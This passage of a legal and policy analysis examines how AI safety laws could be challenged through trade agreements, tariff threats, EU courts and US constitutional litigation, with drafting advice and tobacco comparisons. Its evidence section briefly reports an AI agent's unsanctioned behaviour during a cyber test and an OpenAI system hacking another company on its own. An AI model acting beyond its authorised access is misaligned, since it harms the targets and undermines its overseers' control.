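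The three governments could settle this in their current review of the agreement. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* from ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals, lists an AI-specific interpretation or side letter on source code and model weights as a possible change. Nearly every major industry group wants to keep the digital chapter intact, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations*.

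### Access before release and access after an incident

Suppose Canada required every developer to let a regulator examine each new frontier model before release. If the regulator only gave the model questions and tasks, Article 19.16 would not apply, because such tests need no access to code. If Canada also required developers to hand over the training code, it would be making access to code a condition of distributing the software, which the article forbids unless an exception applies.

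Canada's defence would depend on the word "specific" in the exception for regulators. A developer would argue that the word means one product and a particular reason to examine it, such as a report that the model had helped someone break into a bank. On this reading, a duty that applies to every model is the kind of general condition the article bans.

Canada could answer that each check before release is an examination of one specific model. The exception lists inspections and examinations separately from investigations and enforcement actions, which suggests that a regulator doesn't need to suspect wrongdoing. The ban would still serve a purpose under this reading, because it would stop Canada from publishing the code or passing it to Canadian rivals. The developer's reading is probably a little stronger, since Canada's reading would let a government present almost any blanket demand as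 a series of specific ones. If Canada asked for the code after an incident, the exception would clearly cover the request, provided the regulator kept the code safe.

The CPTPP has no such exception, but the result may be similar because its ban applies only when access to code is a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of software. A blanket demand for code before release is clearly such a condition. An order to hand over code after an incident is not obviously one, unless the regulator threatens to take the product off the market.

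Both agreements also have general exceptions. One allows measures necessary to protect human life or health. To rely on it, Canada would have to show that testing the model from the outside was not enough, much as Scotland had to show that a tax could not replace its minimum alcohol price. Another lets each government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. That would be a plausible defence for checking whether a model can design pathogens, but a poor one for checking a hiring tool.

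The USMCA's digital chapter also does not apply to information that a government holds or to measures for collecting it. Read literally, this exclusion would let regulators collect any code and make the exception for specific investigations redundant, so a panel would probably read the exclusion more narrowly.

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *CUSMA 2026* warns that Article 19.16 could impede AI regulation, while ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) defends the clause as protection against forced disclosure of intellectual property. Both concerns are reasonable, but a law like California's SB 53 would avoid the conflict because it requires documents and incident reports, not code.

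The EU belongs to neither agreement, but its AI Act is an example of a law that requires more access without making a blanket demand. Since July 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been responsible for testing some high-risk systems before release. Under the Act, authorities can see a high-risk system's source code only if they make a reasoned request and tests and documents have not been enough. The EU's 2020 trade agreement with Britain also has a source-code clause, with an exception for regulators who enforce online safety laws.

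### Who can bring a claim

Only a government can enforce either source-code clause, so a developer needs a government to take its complaint to a panel. If the panel finds a breach and the losing country does not fix it, the winning country can suspend trade benefits, usually by raising tariffs, but the developer gets no damages. American law bars private parties from using the USMCA to challenge a state law in court, although the federal government can do so.

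An investor can go to arbitration without its government only where an investment treaty or chapter allows it, as Philip Morris did against Australia and Uruguay. Under the USMCA, American investors can now bring new claims of this kind against Mexico but not against Canada. They could not sue Mexico for breaching the source-code clause itself, so a developer would have to argue, for example, that Mexico had expropriated its code. To use the CPTPP's investment rules, an American developer would need a subsidiary in a member country. The award against Philip Morris in the Australian case suggests that the developer would have to set up the subsidiary before a dispute was foreseeable.

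### Tariff threats over digital rules

The US government can also retaliate without bringing a treaty case. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 permits tariffs against countries whose practices are "unjustifiable," "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The administration itself decides whether a practice fits one of these terms, and a practice can be unreasonable even if it breaks no agreement.

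The administration has used this power or threatened to use it several times since mid-2025:

- In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of Brazil that covered digital trade among other subjects (Bhatti, in *USTR Launches Brazil 301 Investigation, Requests Comments*).
- In September 2025 Trump threatened to investigate the EU after it fined Google about $3.5 billion for breaching antitrust rules (Fortnam (2025), in *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*).
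- That December the administration named European firms, including Siemens and Spotify, that might face fees or restrictions (Bloomberg News' *US Threatens to Strike Back Against EU Firms for Digital Tax*).
- By late June 2026 Trump had threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that were planning new taxes on digital services (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).
- On 24 July 2026, a day after the EU fined Google €890 million under its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, Trump announced an investigation of the EU and predicted "a substantial TARIFF". It is unclear whether the US Trade Representative then formally opened one.

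A government has to take such threats seriously because the tariffs could far exceed the fines. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra one-percentage-point tariff on those goods would come to about €5.3 billion a year, roughly six times the July fine, although American buyers would bear part of the cost. The threat was also credible because the White House had announced double-digit tariffs on imports from more than 60 countries the day before, under the same statute.

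Canada's withdrawal of its digital services tax is good evidence that US trade pressure can work. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax in June 2025, and Canada abandoned it two days later, just before the first payments were due. The EU has been more resistant. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) reports that the US Trade Representative confirmed talks with the Commission about the Digital Markets Act in April, but the Commission still fined Google three months later.

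These threats concerned taxes, competition and other digital rules, not AI safety. But the EU's AI Act regulates some of the same companies, so similar threats could follow the first large fine under the Act.

### Challenging the European Commission

The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A company has about two months to ask the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul a Commission decision against it, such as a fine. The company can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misused its powers or violated a higher law such as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

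A lawsuit does not suspend the decision it challenges. To get it suspended, the company has to ask for interim measures and show, among other things, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm without them. In February 2025, the General Court refused such a request from the company behind the pornography site XNXX, which was contesting the site's designation as a very large platform (Digital Policy Alert's *NKL Associates lawsuit against the European Commission*).

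*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the AI Office new powers over chatbots and other systems that developers build on their own models. The Office can order access to a system and inspect a company's premises in the EU. A national judge asked to authorise an inspection can check whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive, but only the Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision was lawful. The Court can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a company that contests a small fine runs some risk of a larger one.

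A company would find it much harder to challenge the AI Act directly. It would have to show that the Act affects it individually, which is rarely true of a law for a whole industry, and the time limit for a direct challenge has passed. But a company that challenges a decision can still argue that the decision rests on an invalid part of the Act.

A company can also raise the point in a national court, for example when it contests a fine from a national authority. The national judge cannot strike down an EU law and has to refer the question to the Court of Justice if there are serious doubts about the law's validity. The answer can take more than a year, as it did in the Scottish alcohol case. A company can't use this route to challenge a Commission decision that it could clearly have contested in time.

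Companies could argue that the AI Act goes beyond the EU's power to improve the internal market, which is the Act's main legal basis. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned almost all tobacco advertising, because the directive relied on that power and much of the ban did nothing for trade between countries. The court upheld a narrower directive in 2006. The EU can answer that 27 different national AI laws would obstruct trade, which is a stronger case than it had for banning advertisements on ashtrays and parasols.

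### The fees that Meta and TikTok challenged

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to pay an annual supervision fee based on their average number of monthly users. In November 2023 the Commission set the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It estimated their user numbers with a common method that relied on outside data, and attached the method to each decision.

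TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued separately. On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions, as described in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The method for calculating the fee was an essential part of the fee, and the Digital Services Act required the Commission to adopt it in a delegated act. The requirement matters because the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a delegated act before it takes effect.

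The companies did not get their money back immediately. The court had found no error in their duty to pay, so it kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments became final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly. The companies had also complained that the method produced disproportionate fees, but the Commission said the court had confirmed that the method was sound, according to The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees* (2025). The consequences were milder for the Commission than for the FDA, which lost its entire cigarette-warning rule in Georgia for withholding data.

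The Commission could make the same mistake under the AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can change that threshold only by delegated act. If it tried to do so through guidelines, a developer could use Meta's argument to challenge a decision based on the new figure.

### The AI Act's delayed duties

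No company appears to have asked the General Court to annul the AI Act. In late 2024, a Bulgarian court hearing a dispute between a telecoms company and a customer asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the Act, but did not ask whether it is valid. Developers of general-purpose models have had little to challenge so far, because the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026.

The July amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems and left most of the others alone:

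| Duty | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

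Companies that make or use hiring tools gained 16 more months to comply without having to sue. The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. That explanation is believable, since White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that many of the standards are still unfinished, although Washington was threatening tariffs over other EU digital rules in the same months.

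The amendments also banned nudification systems from 2 December 2026. xAI's suit against Minnesota suggests that companies could challenge this ban early, but it is narrower than Minnesota's law in one important respect. A company whose general image tool sometimes produces nudified pictures breaks the EU rule only if those pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation's preamble also explains why the ban is a justified limit on free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, so the Court of Justice would have the legislators' defence to consider in any challenge.

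## How regulators prepare

Much of what decides a lawsuit happens months or years before a company files it. The main cases compare like this:

| Rule | Main ground of attack | Outcome | Years of delay | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's plain packs | Property, investment, trade | Government won | 0 | Early announcement and early evidence |
| FDA's 1996 tobacco rule | Agency authority | Government lost | 14 | Congress had not given the power |
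| FDA's graphic warnings | Speech, then authority and procedure | Still blocked | More than 14 | Stated purpose; 11 warnings for nine |
| Massachusetts cigarette ingredients | Taking of trade secrets | Government lost | Permanent | No protection for recipes |
| New York calorie counts | Preemption | Lost, then won | 0.75 | Definition of a covered restaurant |
| New York soda limit | Agency authority | Government lost | Permanent | No vote by legislators |
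| San Francisco soda warning | Speech | Government lost | Apparently permanent | No evidence for the warning's size |
| Scotland's minimum alcohol price | EU trade law | Government won | 5 | Evidence against a tax as the alternative |
| Yukon's cancer label | Threats only | Government gave up | Permanent | No money for a defence |
| California's AB 2013 | Speech, trade secrets | In force, appeal pending | 0 | General summaries; xAI's vague evidence |
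| Colorado's first AI Act | Speech, commerce, equal protection | Replaced | 0.5, then lighter duties | Officials already wanted changes |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | Speech | Suspended during appeal | 0.2 so far | Breadth of the ban; xAI's late filing |

Most of these governments had good evidence that the product did harm. Those that lost in court usually lacked the power to act, had drafted the rule badly, or could not justify one detail of it. Because these are prominent cases, a regulator can't use the table to estimate its odds in court.

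### Before drafting

A regulator should first check that it has legal authority to act, because evidence can't make up for a lack of it. The safest course is for the legislature to vote on the duty itself and list each power the agency will need, such as demanding test results or licensing auditors. This makes the law less flexible, since a list written in 2027 will miss some of the dangers of 2029, and it lets lobbyists attack each power separately. A reasonable compromise is to let the agency update numbers and technical definitions but leave new kinds of duty to the legislature.

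The next decision is the law's stated purpose. Under the *Central Hudson* test, judges consider only the interests that the government itself puts forward. They may not substitute better ones, as the Supreme Court explained in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), a case about Florida's ban on accountants soliciting clients in person. "Giving customers accurate information about safety tests" is therefore a safer purpose than "preventing AI catastrophes", because a state would struggle to prove that a disclosure law prevents catastrophes. However, the FDA's experience shows that a modest purpose makes it harder to argue that a delay would be harmful.

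A law with two purposes can survive a legal challenge if the record supports the legally safer one by itself. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The government wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users and from secretly manipulating what they saw. The second reason arguably concerned the content of speech, which could have led to strict scrutiny. The justices avoided that question because the record showed that Congress would have passed the law for the data reason alone. They relied partly on a House report that dealt overwhelmingly with data collection.

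Regulators should also study alternatives before they choose a rule. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), Massachusetts lost a case over buffer zones around abortion clinics partly because it had not considered less restrictive measures that worked elsewhere. For an AI disclosure law, the obvious alternatives are voluntary publication, confidential reports, state testing, and direct limits on what developers do. A short memorandum can compare what each would achieve and cost. A company that sues will probably obtain the memorandum, so writing it honestly carries some risk. If it shows that an alternative is better, the regulator should change the rule.

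### Drafting the duty

In advice published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest starting with the problem and the information needed to solve it. They recommend asking for facts and avoiding the government's framing of contested issues. For example, "How many of these 20 hacking tasks did the model complete?" is easier to defend than "How dangerous is the model?" They also recommend connecting each disclosure to a product and how the company develops it or people use it, especially where the information helps customers evaluate the product.

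They also warn that when a badly designed law loses in court, the ruling can set a precedent that makes better laws harder to defend, including those in other states.

If a law requires developers to disclose only facts, they can publish a test score that few readers understand. A legislature can partly address this by requiring two documents: a public one that contains the facts, and a confidential one in which the developer explains to the regulator what it thinks they mean.

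The scope of an AI safety law should depend on something neutral, such as computing power or revenue. In the Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), cable companies challenged a federal law that made them carry local television stations. The law covered every system with more than 300 subscribers, and an operator could not reduce its duty by changing its programmes. This neutrality helped persuade the justices to use a test less severe than strict scrutiny. A computing threshold is neutral in the same way, because a developer can't escape it by changing its model's output.

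A very high threshold creates a legal problem because the law may cover only a handful of developers, and the Court has been suspicious of taxes that fell on only a few newspapers. The legislature should explain in its findings what makes those developers different. It must also accept that a small but dangerous model may not be covered.

### Clauses for a partial defeat

A severability clause asks the court to keep the rest of a law if it strikes down one part. A general clause may not be enough, as the FDA found when it had not said which of its 11 warnings should survive. The clause should name the parts that can stand alone, and the government's lawyers should raise it at the first hearing. Drafters can test the clause by deleting each part of the law in turn and checking whether the rest still makes sense. Even with a good clause, the parts that survive may be the least useful.

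A fallback duty replaces a provision that a court strikes down. A 1985 budget law gave an official whom Congress could remove the power to determine automatic spending cuts, and it included a fallback that required Congress to vote on the cuts instead. The fallback took effect after the Supreme Court struck down the official's role in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), but it was weaker because the cuts were no longer automatic.

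In an AI law, the fallback could be a confidential filing. If a judge suspended the duty to publish a document, the developer would have to send it to the regulator instead. The clause should cover preliminary injunctions as well as final rulings, and apply only to the developers that the order protects, so that all others keep publishing. But a challenger could cite the fallback as the legislature's own admission that a less restrictive rule would do. The law's findings should therefore explain what publication achieves that a confidential filing can't, such as warning the people who defend computer networks.

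An AI law could also have a saving clause that exempts trade secrets, like the one for property in Australia's plain packaging law. Such a clause makes the whole law harder to strike down, but it leaves companies unsure of their duties until a court rules, and some will publish too little in the meantime.

Staged commencement gives each duty its own starting date. Duties that are inexpensive to meet and legally safe, such as confidential incident reports, can start within months, while audits start later, once standards exist. A lawsuit over the audits then need not delay the reports. The drawback is that the strongest protections take effect last, which gives opponents more time to lobby against them.

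A review clause requires the regulator to report by a set date on whether the law works. Scotland's review and sunset clauses helped it defend its minimum alcohol price. Under American free-speech tests, such clauses don't formally count in a law's favor, but a review may make the prediction behind the law look more careful and produce evidence for later cases. A review clause without a sunset clause is safer, because a sunset clause ends the law if a busy legislature doesn't renew it.

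### Proving a harm that has not happened

A frontier safety law aims to prevent disasters that have not occurred, so a challenger will argue that the state is guessing. Courts let governments act on predictions, but they require stronger evidence when they apply a stricter standard of review.

In *Edenfield*, Florida feared that accountants who approached new clients would deceive them or become lenient auditors. It offered no studies or anecdotes, only a sworn statement that mostly repeated the state's reasons. The accountants' professional association had looked into these fears and reported that it knew of no data supporting them. Florida lost because a government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it "to a material degree".

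Two years later, the Florida Bar won with fairly modest evidence for its rule barring lawyers from writing to victims and their relatives for 30 days after an accident. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc.* (1995), the Supreme Court accepted a 106-page summary of a two-year study, which included complaints from recipients and a survey in which 54% said that such contact violated privacy. The dissenters objected that the summary barely described the survey's methods. The majority did not require those details, and noted that governments have relied on studies from other places. The FDA's loss in Georgia shows that an agency can't be so relaxed about its data.

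*Turner* deals more directly with predictions. Congress expected cable companies to drop local stations and the stations to deteriorate or fail, which would hurt the 40% of households without cable. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that courts should defer to such forecasts if Congress has drawn "reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence". But he thought the evidence was incomplete. About 20% of cable systems said they had dropped or refused to carry a station, and nobody had shown that any station had gone bankrupt or lost serious revenue as a result.

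The justices sent the case back, and 18 months of further fact-finding followed. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1997), five justices upheld the law, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. Justice Kennedy had broken Congress's prediction into steps and asked for evidence of each, which is a good way for a regulator to check its own case. But he was writing about Congress, and a state legislature can't be sure of the same deference.

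Courts applying strict scrutiny demand much stronger evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link to harm and asked for the deference that Congress had received in *Turner*. Justice Antonin Scalia refused, writing that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Most of the studies showed only correlation, and their leading author had admitted that cartoons had similar effects. California had not restricted cartoons, which cast doubt on its motive.

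Calvert, Bunker and Bissell suggest that *Brown* may set too high a standard for social science. This criticism is especially strong for AI catastrophes, because a state that had to prove a direct causal link might have to wait until one happened.

In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court upheld a federal law aimed at a harm that might not yet have occurred. The Court found the government's fear reasonable because China had a long record of collecting Americans' data elsewhere, even if it had never used TikTok to do so. The D.C. Circuit (2024) had gone further and held that the law passed strict scrutiny. But the law concerned a foreign adversary, a subject on which judges defer heavily to the federal government, and the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow. A state will probably gain more from drafting its law to avoid strict scrutiny than from commissioning another study to satisfy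 it.

### What AI evidence can prove

Suppose a state requires developers to publish the results of hacking tests before they release a model, and a developer sues. Following *Turner*, the state could divide its argument into four claims:

1. Frontier models can break into well-protected networks.
2. People who would misuse that ability are likely to get it.
3. Developers would not publish enough voluntarily.
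4. Publication would reduce the damage.

The state has strong evidence of what the models can do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. One of those successes took just over five hours and about $50 of computing. If the runs were independent, a statistician could testify with 95% confidence that the model's success rate on that network is at least 78%.

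Other tests support the same conclusion. In April, the best model AISI tested completed an easier network in only 3 of 10 attempts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a separate evaluator, Irregular, includes challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the most difficult category. These results are far better evidence than Florida had about accountants. They are also more direct than the video-game studies, because the testers watched the models do what the state is worried about.

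The developer's expert would reply that AISI switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The tests therefore don't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. AISI itself makes the point about safeguards, and a state's witness should raise it before the developer's side does.

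The state could connect the tests to misuse by pointing to open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. AISI found in 2025 that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and it later measured a smaller gap. If the gap did not widen, criminals could have similar abilities within a year. However, AISI cautions that its finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

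The case for publication is weaker. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the December tests, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. This suggests that published results can prompt defenders to prepare, but a state would still want evidence that some of them did. It would also need examples of results that a developer withheld or published late, especially since California itself found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

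Incident reports can show that a danger occurs outside the laboratory. They are often confidential, and although a judge can read them under seal, a state should try to make its case from public material. The justices decided the TikTok case on public material, although the government had filed classified evidence. AISI has published an incident report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a cyber test, and SB 53 requires California to publish anonymised summaries of incidents each year from 2027.

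Developers' own risk reports are useful to regulators in court because a company can't easily call a danger imaginary after describing it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a "Critical" capability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. That statement would hurt OpenAI most in a lawsuit it brought itself, because xAI could answer that it concerns somebody else's model. If states often quote these reports in court, developers' lawyers will have a reason to make future ones bland.

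All this evidence goes out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of the hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, so a state whose law takes a year to come into force will need to update its evidence before the first hearing.

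### After the law passes

The Minnesota judge ruled on xAI's request for a restraining order four days after the company sued. A state should therefore have sworn statements ready when its governor signs a law. It needs one from the official in charge on how a delay would harm the public, one from a technical expert, and one from an economist on the cost of compliance. Lawyers can also draft answers to the likely claims in advance.

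The best evidence of how burdensome a law is may come from companies that have already complied with it. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes an outside brief that argues xAI has followed AB 2013 without apparent harm to its business and has identified no concrete burden. A regulator could strengthen that argument by asking developers, a few months after the law takes effect, how many hours compliance took.

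States with similar laws can share this work. Montana, Virginia and 19 other states joined one brief in the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024). States could also share expert witnesses, test data and draft arguments, under an agreement that keeps the drafts confidential. If a good technical report cost $300,000 and ten states split the bill, each would pay $30,000, less than the $46,190 that Colorado has given its attorney general for the first year of its new AI law. A fund like the one that helps poorer countries defend their tobacco laws could pay for more. One risk is that a mistake in the shared report would weaken all ten states' defences.

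Outside groups can add expertise that a state lacks. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and its co-signatories told the Ninth Circuit that training datasets have contained child sexual abuse material. The Open Markets Institute (2026) joined a separate brief, which a data-integrity coalition wrote. But these briefs come with two problems:

- They often arrive on appeal, when it is late to add evidence. In *Brown*, Justice Breyer researched the effects of video games himself, and Scalia objected that most of the material was outside the record.
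- A brief may defend the law for reasons that the state never gave, which a court applying *Central Hudson* should ignore.

A state should therefore recruit outside experts before the first hearing and get their evidence into the trial court.

Finally, officials should decide before any lawsuit which parts of a law they would be willing to amend. For a frontier AI law, they might insist on incident reports but agree to keep risk assessments confidential. Otherwise they may have to make that choice in a hurry after a court issues an injunction against the law.

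An early amendment can also prevent a bad precedent. New York City relaxed its restrictions on transporting handguns while the Supreme Court was considering a challenge to them, and in 2020 the Court sent the case back without deciding whether the old rule was constitutional. Amending a law can save money too, because a state that loses a constitutional case usually has to pay the winner's legal fees. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Court held that challengers who have won only a preliminary injunction can't claim those fees if the state then repeals the law and the case ends. But companies may learn that suing brings concessions, so a state should amend only the parts it can't defend.

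### Redrafting a weak clause

A legislator worried about AI might propose this hypothetical clause:

> Any company that publishes a safety policy for an advanced AI system shall post on its website a full account of the system's dangers to society, including bias and misinformation, and explain why the system is safe. The Department may impose any further requirements it considers necessary to protect the public. This section takes effect immediately.

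A stronger version would ask for less:

> (a) The purpose of this section is to give factual information about tests to businesses that buy AI models or defend computer networks.
>
> (b) It applies to a developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and offers customers in this state a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.
>
> (c) Before offering the model, the developer shall publish a list of its tests of the model's ability to break into computer networks. For each test, the list shall give the date, the tester, the number of attempts and successes, and whether safeguards were on. A developer that ran no tests shall say so. The developer may add any comment.
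>
> (d) The developer shall send the Department, in confidence, any written assessment it has made of what the results mean for public safety.
>
> (e) The developer may omit from the published list anything that would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker, if it describes the kind of information omitted and sends the Department the full list in confidence. The Department may publish an omitted item only if a court agrees.
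>
> (f) If a court suspends subsection (c) for a developer, that developer shall send the list to the Department in confidence while the order lasts.
>
> (g) Subsections (c) and (d), and each item in the list, can stand alone. The legislature would have enacted each without the others.
>
> (h) The Department may change the computing threshold by rule after publishing its data and reasons. It may not add new duties.
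>
> (i) Subsection (d) applies from 1 September 2027 and subsection (c) from 1 January 2028. The Department shall report on their usefulness by 1 January 2031.

All but one of these changes answer a likely objection, and each has a cost:

| Change | Objection it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Purpose of informing buyers and defenders | The state can't prove that a list prevents attacks | A delay looks less urgent |
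| (b) Size and computing power, not a published policy | "Advanced" is vague; a company could escape by withdrawing its policy; the law reaches business in other states | Misses small models and those used only inside a company |
| (c) Test results, not "dangers to society" | The state is compelling opinions on contested subjects | Bias and misinformation drop out |
| (c) A statement if there were no tests | Developers could avoid the duty by not testing | Still doesn't require a test |
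| (c) Freedom to comment | The list drowns out the company's own message | The comment may mislead readers |
| (d) Assessments go only to the Department | Publishing a judgment about harm invites strict scrutiny | The public doesn't see the assessment |
| (e) Omissions, with a court deciding disputes | Publication takes trade secrets | Developers may omit too much |
| (f) Confidential fallback | None; it preserves some oversight if the state loses | Suggests a less restrictive alternative |
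| (g) Specific severability | A court can't tell what should survive | A shorter list may be less useful |
| (h) Limited rulemaking power | The agency is making the legislature's decisions | New duties need a new law |
| (i) Later dates and a review | Companies had no time to comply; the law rests on an untested prediction | Protection starts later |

A developer could still object to publishing the number of successful attacks, because a high number makes its product look dangerous. The state would answer that a bank choosing an AI agent for its own network wants to know that number. Sworn statements from a few such customers would probably help the state more than another study of AI risk.

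## How far the comparison with tobacco holds

Cigarette companies argued that warnings forced them to speak and that publishing ingredients would take their trade secrets. xAI makes both arguments against California's training-data law. Both industries also sue before a rule takes effect, although xAI has sued much closer to the date. It sued California three days and Minnesota five days before their laws took effect, while British American Tobacco sued a year before Australian packs had to change.

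Both industries have also sought preemption. Cigarette companies lobbied Congress and went to court themselves, whereas in AI the lobbying and the lawsuits have mostly come from different companies. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) describes OpenAI's March 2025 request that the federal government override state AI laws. Meta has argued for the same, but neither company brought any of the AI suits described above. Only the US Justice Department has both sought preemption of state AI laws and gone to court.

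Campaigners who make the comparison with tobacco usually have tactics other than litigation in mind. Jones and Sunderland (2025), in *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics*, focus on funding for researchers, newspapers and congressional fellowships, and don't discuss suits against regulators. They report that Google's grants to European news outlets rose from 22 to 276 in about a year, while the EU was pursuing the company over antitrust and copyright. The timing suggests a link, though a new grant programme would have grown anyway.

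### A study of industry influence

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count such tactics in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control over the officials or rules meant to restrain it. The researchers listed 27 ways this can happen, drawing partly on work about tobacco, oil and drug companies, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection they had made of articles about capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around three AI summits between late 2023 and March 2025.

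Two researchers labelled each article separately and then settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances of capture, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common category was evading existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. Sixteen articles included the argument that regulation stifles innovation.

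These numbers depend heavily on the researchers' judgment and on the choice of articles. Before discussion, the two researchers had chosen identical labels for 21 articles and had no label in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the collected articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. Birhane and colleagues call the study descriptive and don't claim that any tactic changed a rule.

None of the study's 27 categories covers suing to block a rule, and the paper mentions lawsuits mainly as something campaigners could use against companies. The Reuters articles also end nine months before xAI's first suit. The study is some evidence that AI companies lobby and argue as tobacco companies did, but it can't show whether they sue to delay regulation.

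### Harm, evidence and speech

Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended. When the FDA chose its first graphic warnings in 2011, scientists had been linking smoking to lung cancer for more than half a century. AI models are useful to many people. The disasters that frontier safety laws aim to prevent have not happened, so a state has to defend those laws with predictions.

Some smaller harms have already occurred. The Associated Press reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own. A sponsor of Illinois's frontier AI law said that attackers had used AI against a municipal water utility (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

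Regulatory mistakes also do more harm in AI. A useless warning on a cigarette pack does the public almost no harm, while a badly designed AI rule could keep a good medical tool off the market. Judges therefore have reason to examine AI bans and licensing rules more closely than cigarette labels. This applies much less to a law that only makes developers publish documents, because publication hardly slows anything down.

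AI rules also come closer to regulating speech than tobacco rules did. Nobody argued that a cigarette was speech, and the tobacco companies' free-speech claims concerned packs and advertisements. A chatbot produces text and images, so a rule about the product can easily become a rule about content, which is xAI's objection to Minnesota's ban. That objection would deserve a hearing even if xAI mainly wanted to delay the law. On compelled disclosure, however, the cigarette companies had a stronger complaint than AI developers do, because the FDA wanted warnings to cover half of the front and back of every pack, while California wants a page on a website.

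AI executives also talk about danger in a way that tobacco executives never did. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that cigarette companies kept asking for more research, while AI companies stress future catastrophe to distract politicians from present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. If he is right, we would expect companies to welcome frontier safety laws and fight laws about present harms. xAI's lawsuits fit this, since they challenge laws on training data, discrimination and fake nudes. But frontier safety laws are also cheap to follow, which explains the same pattern without any intent to distract.

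### What the companies support and oppose

xAI brought all three of the AI suits examined here, so they are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Its rivals' records are mixed. The table relies mostly on Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), which comes from a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules and covers the period up to November 2025.

| Company | California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Federal preemption |
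|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Concerns, then cautious support | Supported | None listed | Opposed in 2025, though it prefers federal rules |
| OpenAI | Opposed | None listed | None listed | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed by a group with ties to Google | Wanted federal leadership |
| Meta | Opposed | None listed | Opposed through trade groups | Supported |
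| xAI | Musk supported it | None listed | None listed | None listed |

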